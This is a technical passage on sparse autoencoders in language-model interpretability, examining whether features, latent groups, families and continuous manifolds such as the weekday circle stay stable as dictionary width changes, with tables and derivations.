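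### Loss recovered across widths

The most direct published evidence on width concerns all the latents together. A researcher can replace the real activations at a layer with an SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the network becomes at predicting text. With $L(\cdot)$ for the prediction loss, the standard score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L(\mathbf{0}) - L(\hat{\mathbf{x}})}{L(\mathbf{0}) - L(\mathbf{x})}$$

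It is 1 if the reconstruction works as well as the real activations and 0 if it works no better than setting them all to zero. A stricter version replaces the zeros with the average activation. Leask and colleagues report both for their GPT-2 SAEs:

| Latents | Loss recovered against zeros | Loss recovered against the average |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| 1,536 | 0.942 | 0.915 |
| 6,144 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
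| 24,576 | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| 98,304 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

Wider dictionaries preserve the network's behaviour better, and even the narrowest preserves most of it. This matters because a dictionary that badly damaged the network's predictions would be a poor tool for studying causal effects.

But the score doesn't show that any single effect is stable, because it depends only on the sum of the latents' contributions. Suppose the latents in one dictionary contribute 2.0 and 1.0 to a logit, and those in another contribute 2.9 and 0.1. Both pairs add up to 3.0. If the sums match for every output, the dictionaries get the same score, even though their individual latents have different effects. The score is also an average over tokens, so a dictionary could lose an effect that matters only for rare text and still score well.

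Leask and colleagues give one example of individual latents that agree across widths. A latent in their 768-latent dictionary and one in their 1,536-latent dictionary have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99, fire strongly on the same inputs and promote similar tokens. The similar effect on tokens is unsurprising, since the directions are almost the same. Latents that have split are a harder case, and Shi and colleagues say that evidence of splitting should be followed by a causal test of whether the resulting latents have distinct roles.

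### What happens when researchers intervene on groups

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another on the way to a particular output, can treat a group of latents as one causal unit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues made these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a relative of the SAE that reconstructs what a layer computes. They grouped latents with related meanings and roles into "supernodes" by hand. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, one supernode represented Texas. Replacing its activity with that of a California supernode from another prompt changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

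A grouped node like this could survive splitting, because it doesn't matter whether the dictionary has three Texas units or thirty. However, the experiment used only one dictionary, and grouping by hand doesn't provide a fixed rule to apply at other widths. A researcher who knows which effect to expect might choose the groups that produce it.

Hoang and colleagues instead selected latents by a fixed criterion. For each of four tasks, they chose the latents that fired on at least 90 percent of examples and met a similar requirement across families of prompts, then ablated them together. One task gives the model made-up rules, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and asks it to complete one. The table shows accuracy on examples that the intact model had answered correctly.

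| SAE design | Latents removed | Accuracy | Accuracy after removing matched random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| TopK | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

In all three designs and on all four tasks, removing the selected latents did more damage than removing random latents matched in number, frequency and strength of firing. The claim that each dictionary has a group of latents on which the task depends therefore holds across the designs. No claim about the size of the effect does, because the drop in accuracy ranges from 29 to 82 points, even though all three SAEs had the same width and read the same layer.

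*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports ablating latents in a small reasoning model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the most active latents did no more harm than removing the same number at random, and the pattern was similar across dictionary sizes. This agreement across widths means little, because almost any group of latents would have had the same effect. Still, the most active latents may have had nothing in common, so the result doesn't rule out stable effects for groups chosen by meaning.

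There is some evidence that latents produced by a split share an effect. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) modified methods that steer with the latents that best distinguish, say, positive from negative text. They replaced some of these latents with lower-ranked ones whose directions are close to those of high-ranked ones. Success rates rose in every comparison, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. One would expect this if the neighbours are fragments of the same broader latent, but Liu and colleagues worked within single dictionaries and never identified a parent.

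Arad and colleagues' results complicate the practice of grouping latents by the inputs on which they fire. They distinguish latents whose directions match the tokens that activate them from latents that make the model produce the matching tokens. The two properties rarely occurred together in their sample from SAEs with about 16,000 latents. One latent fired on the word "primary" but could barely make the model more likely to produce it, while another promoted hair-related words without firing mainly on them. Evidence that a class of inputs survives a change of width therefore isn't evidence that an effect on outputs does, or vice versa.

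Selecting latents by their effect on the output improved steering in Arad and colleagues' experiments, but by less than their headline figure of two to three times. That figure compares their results with scores that other researchers had published. Compared with their own rerun without the selection, it raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

### Why two dictionaries may seem to disagree

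The SAE's reconstruction error can also distort a comparison across widths. Suppose removing a group lowers a logit by 2.0, but replacing the real activation with a narrow dictionary's reconstruction has already lowered it by 1.0. A researcher who compares the ablated reconstruction with the original network will report an effect of −3.0. With a wider dictionary, whose error lowers the logit by only 0.2, they will report −2.2. The effect seems to depend on width, although removing the group lowers the logit by 2.0 in both cases.

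Hoang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the reconstruction with and without the latent when they measure individual effects, and by adding the original error back in when they ablate groups. Adding the error back is better for comparing widths because every dictionary then starts from the same activation, rather than from its own reconstruction, where the gradient may be different.

Another problem is choosing where to measure a latent's effect. A latent fires on many tokens, and researchers usually ablate it where it fires most strongly. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) points out that the location then depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point, with small differences in settings such as learning rate or sparsity, so that each latent had a counterpart in the others. For Gemma 2 2B, matching latents in any two SAEs fired most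 strongly on the same token only 13.9 percent of the time.

Noël then estimated how much of the variation in measured effects came from particular latents having different effects in different dictionaries. For latents that fired in all six dictionaries on at least one shared token, this share was 7.6 percent in one model and 11.9 percent in another when each dictionary was measured at its own tokens. Measuring every dictionary at the same tokens cut the share to about zero in the first model and 2.4 percent in the second.

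This is encouraging for the realist. But restricting the comparison to such latents had already removed much of the disagreement, which was 18.4 and 24.8 percent in the full samples. The six SAEs also had the same width. A parent and its successors have no shared starting point, and they may fire together on fewer tokens.

A latent's effect can also vary with context. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents, each in many different prompts, and found that few changed the logits in a consistent direction. Effects were especially scattered for latents involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. This makes sense, because a latent that helps with copying should promote whichever word comes next in the passage being copied. Its effect may be consistent when described as "makes the copied word more probable", even though the word differs between prompts. A researcher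 who compares widths using a fixed list of tokens could miss such an effect.

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that fire on only one vocabulary token. Deleting one lowered the model's logit for that token in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE setting. But with one public family of SAEs, the token's rank among the predictions stayed within a factor of two of its original value in 96 to 98 percent of cases. Cho and colleagues describe these latents as locally redundant. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the network never uses the information, because something else may compensate when it is missing. Ablating all the successors at once accounts for redundancy among them, but not for later layers that rebuild the lost information.

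Chance differences between training runs may be large too. In *A survey detection channel*, SAEs with the same width and sparsity but different random seeds differed by up to 18.4 points on the paper's steering test. A difference between one narrow and one wide dictionary could easily be smaller than that.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to follow one effect from a parent latent to its successors at several widths. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) comes closest, comparing two SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Duan steered with 300 latents from each and tried to predict their side effects from properties such as the length of their decoder directions. Prediction worked at both widths, but using the predictions to select latents that disturbed fewer others gave a clear benefit only in the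 narrower SAE.

The most consistent finding was that longer decoder directions had larger effects, with rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.64. This follows almost directly from the first-order formula, in which the effect grows with the length of the direction, so it reveals little about what the dictionaries learned. Duan also sampled the latents separately at each width, so the study can't show whether any particular effect persisted across widths.

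*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives a reason to expect causal effects to depend somewhat on width. Its penalty on large weights left about 90 percent of the latents unused, and steering improved. The study attributes the improvement to the loss of weak or redundant directions that would otherwise have interfered. The penalty may also have changed the remaining directions, so the result is only indirect evidence about smaller dictionaries.

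A direct test would need the following steps.

1. Train SAEs at several widths on the same activations, with several random seeds at each width.
2. Choose parent latents in a narrow dictionary and use a fixed rule to find their successors in the wider ones, without looking at any effects.
3. On new text, choose tokens where the parent fires and at least one successor fires in every wider dictionary.
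4. At each token, subtract the parent's contribution from the original activation and record the change in every logit. Do the same for the successors' combined contribution.
5. Repeat the last step with random groups that match the successors in number, firing frequency and total strength.

Let $\Delta_m(c)$ be the list of logit changes in context $c$ when the researcher ablates the group from the dictionary of width $m$. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researcher should first subtract the average change from each list. The disagreement between two widths is then

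$$d = \frac{\sum_c \|\Delta_m(c) - \Delta_{m'}(c)\|}{\sum_c \|\Delta_m(c)\| + \sum_c \|\Delta_{m'}(c)\|}$$

This measure is 0 if the effects are identical in every context, about 0.71 if they are equally large but perpendicular, and 1 if they are opposite or only one group has any effect. A value well below the random groups' value would show that the dictionaries match in more than their overall reconstruction. Researchers should also run the test on tokens where only the parent or only a successor fires, because choosing tokens where both fire biases the result towards agreement.

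If the combined effect stayed the same while the successors' individual effects differed, the realist could claim that the combined effect is real and treat the differences as a separate question. Some of those differences might be real too, as with Bricken and colleagues' letter and digit latents for base64. If the combined effect changed steadily with width, even at the same tokens and with the error added back, the most natural conclusion would be that the dictionaries had not found the same effect. A realist could still defend effects that researchers can define without an SAE, but could no longer cite agreement across widths as evidence for them.

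## Families of related features

A latent in a narrow dictionary may correspond to a group of latents in a wider one, as when three base64 latents replace one. The third candidate for surviving a change of width is therefore the family, a group of latents with similar decoder directions or similar firing patterns. A family can survive even if its members change in number and meaning, provided that together they serve the same function.

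One way to make this precise is to compare what two groups add to the reconstruction. If a group $S$ in the narrow dictionary corresponds to a group $L$ in the wide one, then on every input

$$\sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \;\approx\; \sum_{j \in L} f'_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}'_j$$

where the primes mark the wide dictionary. If $S$ and $L$ contain every latent, the two sides are close just because both SAEs are accurate. If each contains one latent, splitting often makes the two sides differ. Families are therefore interesting only if much smaller groups than the whole dictionary satisfy the equation.

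### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to find such groups. It moves latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one and records how the reconstruction changes. They applied it to their eight GPT-2 Small SAEs and to two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The procedure for each pair of neighbouring widths is as follows.

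1. Compare the decoder direction of each latent in the wider SAE with every decoder direction in the narrower one, and keep the highest cosine similarity.
2. Call the latent novel if this similarity is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent if it is above. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.
3. Draw a graph that links a latent in one SAE to a latent in the other whenever their similarity exceeds the threshold. Latents that one can reach from each other by following links form a connected group.
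4. Add the novel latents to the narrower SAE one at a time.
5. For each connected group, remove the members that belong to the narrower SAE and insert those that belong to the wider one.

Adding novel latents tended to lower the error and increased the number of latents active on a token. When Leask and colleagues added all 657 novel latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, the error fell by almost 10 percent. The full difference in error between the two SAEs is about 18 percent, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the wider SAE's improvement. Adding a reconstruction latent without removing anything tended to raise the error, because the combined dictionary represented the same information twice.

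Swapping connected groups almost always reduced the number of active latents. The effect on error is less clear. Across four transitions, from 768 latents to 12,288, the swaps lowered the error on average, but individual swaps generally raised it. An earlier workshop paper by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, described the error as falling monotonically between sizes. These results are compatible if a few swaps lower the error a lot, or if a swap that raises the error by itself lowers it once other latents are in place. The second possibility would be awkward for the realist, because the groups would not be self-contained.

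The change in error also tests correspondence only indirectly. Two reconstructions can be equally far from the real activation in different directions, so a swap could leave the error unchanged while altering what the group contributes. Comparing the two sides of the equation above on each input would be a more direct test.

As a control, Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width and found that 94 percent of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, against 57 percent when they compared the 1,536-latent SAE with the 768-latent one. Most of the mismatch between those two therefore comes from width rather than randomness in training. This result may not hold for every kind of SAE. EleutherAI notes that earlier work found SAEs with an L1 penalty quite stable across random seeds, but that stability may depend on the architecture.

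### Blue squares

Leask and colleagues found that some latents in the wider SAE closely resembled several latents in the narrower one, which suggests that widening a dictionary combines latents as well as splitting them. A family may therefore have several parents, whereas splitting alone would give it one parent and its successors.

Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and reconstruct the blue square with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents even if the network represents colour and shape independently. The larger SAE's latents are more specific but contain no new information.

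Suppose that the six directions in the small SAE are perpendicular and have length one. The blue-square latent then points along

$$\frac{\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, with each of its parts. At a threshold of 0.7 it therefore has links to both. The square latent also has links to red square and green square, which have links to red and green, and so on until all fifteen latents belong to one connected group.

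The nine latents have to replace all six at once. If a researcher replaced only the blue latent with the three blue combinations, the reconstruction of a blue square would include squareness twice, once from the new latent and once from the old square latent. Removing the square latent as well would leave the reconstruction of a red square without a shape.

This case supports the view that families of features, rather than individual features, correspond between dictionaries. The two dictionaries represent the same coloured shapes and differ only in how they divide them into features. But because both divisions belong to the same family, the correspondence doesn't show whether the network treats blueness as a separate property, which would matter to a realist about features.

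### Taking latents apart

The colour and shape case is hypothetical. To find out whether real latents have parts, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs that reconstruct the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. A meta-SAE approximates each decoder direction as a sum of a few directions $\mathbf{m}_k$ from its own dictionary:

$$\mathbf{d}_j \approx \mathbf{c} + \sum_k a_{jk}\,\mathbf{m}_k$$

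The main meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-latents per direction on average.

A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. A latent for Android had parts for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The cities are relevant because Google, which develops Android, is based in California.

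The meta-SAE explained 55.47 percent of the variance of the decoder directions, far more than chance would give. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional space would explain only about 5 percent of another random direction. But the meta-SAE leaves about 45 percent of the variance unexplained, so "Einstein" may also have a component of its own beyond the listed parts.

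Leask and colleagues also had a language model match meta-latents to the latents they came from. The model read descriptions of the meta-latents that were active for one latent and chose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The four wrong options described random latents, so in many cases recognizing the general subject would have been enough. The result is evidence that the meta-latents are relevant to the latent, but weaker evidence that they are its correct parts.

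More important for the question about width, the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. A researcher with only the wide dictionary could therefore recover something like a narrow one, as the inferability condition requires.

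However, some of this agreement may result from the method itself. In Dorrell's unlimited dictionary, which has a latent for every datapoint, the decoder directions would be rescaled activations, so a meta-SAE trained on them would be an ordinary narrow SAE. A dictionary of 49,152 latents trained on 300 million tokens is far from that limit, but its decoder directions may still resemble a sample of activations closely enough to explain part of the match. Repeating the experiment on an untrained network would help show how much of the match reflects what the network has learned.

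### Why families need not form a tree

A latent can belong to several families at once, unlike a species, which biologists place in exactly one genus and one family. "Einstein" belongs with scientists, with Germans and with words that start with E, and none of these groups contains another. Correspondence between latents across widths is also many-to-many, since one latent can have several successors and one successor can have several parents.

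Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same thing with a different measure. They trained SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on a small language model trained on simple children's stories. They then linked latents at neighbouring widths by comparing how strongly each pair fired on tokens where the more specific latent was active. Some latents had several parents. To draw the result as a tree, they attached each latent only to its most similar parent, which they acknowledge hides some of the structure.

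One family shows why the rule for linking latents matters. In the 300-latent SAE, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The 1,000-latent SAE also has a latent for female words, but it doesn't fire on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name has absorbed it. A researcher who looked only at the wider SAE and grouped latents that fire together would miss the link between these two, because they don't fire together. Comparing both with the broad latent in the narrower SAE reveals the connection.

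*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced feature families, which are groups of latents that fire together. The paper's SAEs were trained on embeddings of astronomy and machine learning abstracts rather than on a language model's intermediate activations. An embedding is a vector that a model produces to represent a whole document. The paper distinguishes families, which exist within one SAE, from feature splitting, which relates SAEs of different sizes.

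They calculated how often each pair of latents fired on the same abstract, dropped weak connections, and kept the strongest remaining ones that formed no loops. They then directed each connection from the more frequent latent to the rarer one, which put a broad parent at the top of each family. They repeated the process three times, removing the parents after each round to reveal smaller and partly overlapping families.

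Keeping only connections that form no loops always produces a tree, whatever the data, so the shape of these families is no evidence that the model organizes its concepts in trees. Firing patterns are better evidence, because in a clear hierarchy the specific latents should fire with their parent much more often than with each other. In the astronomy SAEs, they typically fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with each other. In the machine-learning SAEs, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5, so those families were much looser. Depending on the SAE, only 23 to 41 percent of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe well enough to predict the family's firing.

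Latents can also fire together without being related. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examined the common rule that a latent is another's child if it fires almost only when the other does. By this rule, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those political words. Another latent, with no evident meaning, fired on about 20 percent of all tokens and so counted as the parent of many unrelated latents.

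Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. They train a linear probe to find the direction that best distinguishes the tokens on which the child fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with it. The politics latent fails because the time latent's direction has little to do with politics. This is a sensible correction, and it uses two kinds of evidence that can come apart. The studies still define families in quite different ways:

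| Study | What links two latents | Where the latents are |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | Decoder similarity above 0.7 or 0.4 | Neighbouring widths |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Similar firing where the more specific one fires, above 0.6 | Neighbouring widths |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Share of firings in common, above 0.1 | One SAE |
| Cao and colleagues | Firing together, plus alignment with a probe | One SAE |

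A family that appeared under several of these rules would be a better candidate than one that depended on a single rule.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

Some researchers have responded to splitting by changing how SAEs learn. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains several nested dictionaries at once. With $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ for the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the main part of the loss is

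$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2$$

In the largest experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can alone, so they tend to become general. They have to cover "Lily" too, because the smallest dictionary has no later latents to represent it.

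The Matryoshka SAE greatly reduced the problems that come with width. On a test that uses the first letters of words, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE with the same average number of active latents. It needed an average of one latent per letter, while the standard SAE needed three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 percent of the variance instead of 72.

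The same 2,048 latents appear in all five nested dictionaries because the design puts them there, so their persistence across widths fails the non-triviality condition. It would be more informative if separate Matryoshka SAEs, with different nested sizes or random seeds, learned the same general latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the training doesn't guarantee this across runs or levels of sparsity.

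The Matryoshka results show that the loss causes some of the changes between widths. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on both designs, and at the largest width these explained 55 percent of the variance of the standard SAE's decoder directions but only 42 percent of the Matryoshka SAE's, so the standard SAE's latents share more content with each other. The network was the same in both cases, so a realist shouldn't assume that every overlap between latents in one dictionary reflects an overlap in the network.

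The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues goes further by assigning each latent below the top level a single parent, so that the latent can fire only when its parent does. Training periodically moves unused latents to new parents. In tests on GPT-2 Small, it produced more parent-child pairs that met both requirements above than a Matryoshka SAE or two other designs did. This is partly expected because Cao and colleagues designed the architecture to enforce the first requirement and the loss to encourage the second. They also report that the Tree SAE has many dead latents and that some of its pairs still fail.

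A strict tree also can't place a blue-square latent under both blue and square. If the latent sits under blue, the dictionary has no place to record what blue squares and red squares have in common. A Tree SAE will return a tree even if the network represents colour and shape independently. It can be useful for exploring a concept and its special cases, but showing that a single hierarchy exists requires other methods.

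### Does the threshold decide what is real?

Family boundaries depend on a threshold that the researcher picks. In the colour and shape example, a threshold of 0.7 puts all fifteen latents in one family. At 0.71 every link disappears, and the nine combinations count as novel although they contain nothing new. A critic could say that moving from latents to families doesn't solve McAllister's problem of stipulation, because the family boundaries are also stipulated.

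In a blog post that preceded the paper, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) justified the GPT-2 threshold by noting that most latents below about 0.7 lowered the error when added, while most above it raised the error. They still described the threshold as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily". A short calculation suggests why the effect on error should change sign near 0.7.

Suppose that the network's activation contains a component $f\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction of a latent in the wide SAE. Suppose also that the narrow SAE has just one latent nearby, with direction $\mathbf{p}$ and cosine similarity $c$ to $\mathbf{d}$, and that it recovers as much of the component as it can, which is $fc\,\mathbf{p}$. The narrow SAE's error is then $f(\mathbf{d} - c\,\mathbf{p})$, with squared length $f^2(1 - c^2)$. If a researcher adds the wide SAE's latent, the reconstruction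 overshoots by $fc\,\mathbf{p}$, with squared length $f^2c^2$. The addition therefore helps only if

$$c^2 < 1 - c^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c < \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.707$$

So the threshold for GPT-2 is close to the point where a latent stops adding information and starts repeating it, at least in this simple case. That point depends on the two dictionaries, not on anyone's interests.

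The same reasoning may explain why Gemma's threshold is lower. Suppose the narrow SAE has $k$ latents that are perpendicular to each other and each have similarity $c$ to the new one. It then already recovers a share $kc^2$ of the component's squared length, and adding the new latent makes reconstruction worse once $kc^2$ exceeds one half. With three such latents, this happens at a similarity of about 0.41. Whether Gemma's latents overlap like this would have to be tested, but the example shows that the highest single similarity is a crude measure of novelty. A latent for large blue squares, made equally from a size, a colour and a shape, has a similarity of only 0.58 to each part. At a threshold of 0.7 it counts as novel, even though a narrow SAE with all three parts can already reconstruct it fully.

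This reply works for the distinction between novel and reconstruction latents, which concerns one latent at a time. It is not enough for family boundaries, which also depend on how the links connect. At a threshold of 0.7, two linked directions can be about 46 degrees apart, so two latents linked to the same third latent can be perpendicular, as blue and square are. At 0.4, they can be more than 130 degrees apart. A low threshold could chain together latents with little in common until one family contained most of the dictionary, and that family would then agree across widths almost automatically.

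A better approach is to ask how long a family lasts as the threshold changes. Lowering the threshold can only add links, so families can merge but never break up. Let $a$ be the threshold at which the members of a group first become connected as it falls, and let $b$ be the highest similarity between any member and a latent outside the group in the other dictionary. The family then exists unchanged for every threshold $\theta$ in the range

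$$b \le \theta < a$$

Suppose that a base64 latent has similarities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 to its three successors, and that no member of the group has a similarity above 0.45 to any outside latent. The family is then the same at every threshold from 0.45 up to 0.75, so researchers who chose 0.5 and 0.7 would report the same members. If the nearest outsider had a similarity of 0.74, the family's membership would depend on the exact threshold chosen. The colour and shape family is quite stable by this measure. It disappears just above 0.7, but if nothing else in the dictionaries resembles its members, it stays the same at almost every lower threshold.

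This gives the realist a reasonable answer to McAllister. The researcher chooses the threshold, but the range over which a family persists is a fact about the two dictionaries, and a wide range is evidence that the boundary isn't an artefact of the choice. Drawing a conclusion about the network itself takes further argument. Chance resemblance is not a serious worry, since a random direction's best match among 768 others in GPT-2's space would have a similarity of only about 0.11. But real activations are less evenly spread than random directions, so a stricter control would build a dictionary from randomly chosen activations and look for families there.

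Leask and colleagues tested how well different thresholds predict the effect of adding a single latent, but this doesn't measure how far whole families persist across widths. Their stitching also moved between neighbouring widths, and families linked one step at a time could drift, so that a group at 768 latents is linked to something quite different at 12,288. Comparing distant widths directly would reveal this. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives one encouraging example. A weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE has successors in the 49,152-latent SAE, some for individual days and some for several days. The original latent's direction is close to the average of the individual days' directions. This family appears to persist across a 64-fold increase in width, although the days of the week may form a family because the latents sample a continuous structure.

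Families also have to support predictions, and the evidence is weakest here. Stitching measures reconstruction error, which SAE training already minimizes. A more demanding test would define the families on one body of text, then compare what their narrow and wide members contribute on another, including rare inputs on which few members fire. Researchers would also need the ablation test for parents and successors, because groups that contribute almost equally to a reconstruction can still differ in a direction that later layers are sensitive to.

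## Continuous structures covered by many features

Some families of latents may be samples from a continuous shape, much as the hour marks on a clock face are samples from a circle. A wider SAE might then sample the same shape at more points. The shape is therefore the fourth candidate for surviving a change of width.

Mathematicians call such a shape a manifold. It can be a curve, a surface or something with more dimensions, as long as any small enough piece looks nearly straight or flat. A circle takes two dimensions to draw, but it is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, the angle, fixes a position on it. Different positions on a feature manifold correspond to different values of one property, such as temperature or date.

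The best-known example is the circle of weekdays. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for modular addition, where counting restarts after the last item, so three days after Saturday is Tuesday. They concluded that the circles represent time continuously.

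### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a network's activations lie on a circle of radius one, and an SAE covers the circle with $k$ evenly spaced latents. Only one latent fires at a time, with whatever strength gives the best reconstruction. If the activation is at an angle $\theta$ to the latent's direction, the best strength is $\cos\theta$ and the squared error is $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$. The error is largest halfway between two neighbouring latents, which is $180/k$ degrees from each:

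$$E_{\max}(k) = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{180^\circ}{k}\right)$$

The worst error is 0.25 with 6 latents, 0.067 with 12 and 0.017 with 24. Each doubling cuts it to roughly a quarter but never to zero, so an SAE can always reduce the error by adding latents, even though the circle stays the same. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, conjecture that much of the feature splitting researchers have observed happens because SAEs trace manifolds like this circle.

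Allowing only one latent to fire is a strict limit, however. If two can fire together, four latents pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. The L1 penalty still gives an SAE some reason to add more. When the two nearest latents reconstruct a point exactly, their values add up to at most

$$\frac{1}{\cos(180^\circ/k)}$$

which is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. The sum can never fall below 1, so the later latents save very little. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of these three sizes on points from a circle. The larger ones did divide the circle into shorter arcs, and this lowered the loss slightly.

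### How far the splitting goes

Even a slight saving can matter if the feature is common enough. An SAE might do better by adding a hundredth latent to a common manifold than by adding a first latent for something rare. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of different features that the SAE finds grows only as

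$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

The exponent is less than one, so the number of features found per latent falls towards zero as the SAE grows. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

This would explain why splitting seems to have no natural end, but only if the activations all have about the same length. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped reducing the loss at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. They consider varying lengths more realistic because a feature can be present more or less strongly.

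Geometry suggests why. Suppose a latent fires when $r\cos\theta$ exceeds a threshold, where $r$ is the activation's length and $\theta$ its angle from the middle of the latent's arc. To fire on the weakest inputs ($r = 0.5$) at the middle of the arc, the latent needs a threshold below 0.5. But then it also fires on the strongest inputs ($r = 2$) up to about 75 degrees on either side, where $\cos\theta$ is 0.25. So the latent can't respond to inputs of every strength and still fire only within a narrow arc.

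A TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest latent values, may not have this problem, because doubling an activation's length leaves the ranking of the latents much the same. Michaud and colleagues tested two designs with thresholds, ReLU and JumpReLU, but not TopK. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged, which determines what it can find and what it may miss. ReLU and JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary can separate a concept from everything else. TopK assumes that concepts differ by angle and all have the same number of dimensions.

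These assumptions affect how SAEs divide real activations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five SAE designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and mapped which latent responded most strongly in each region around the weekday circle. The designs divided the space differently, with TopK making angular divisions and the L1 design making linear ones. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. We therefore can't treat the number of pieces or their outlines as facts about the network.

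### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a feature manifold. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, using prose that the researchers wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Court rulings, emails and source code often have a maximum line length, so a model trained on them has to predict where lines break. The tokens it receives carry no information about their length, so it must compute how many characters are already on the line.

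A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. In one with 10 million latents, ten respond to the number of characters so far. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. At most counts, two latents are active.

Gurnee and colleagues also calculated the average activation for each count from 1 to 150, which requires no dictionary. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 percent of their variance. The ten latents alone reproduce almost the same curve, with slight kinks near their own directions. The model does not store the count along a straight line, although a linear probe's high accuracy in predicting it (R² = 0.985) might suggest that it does.

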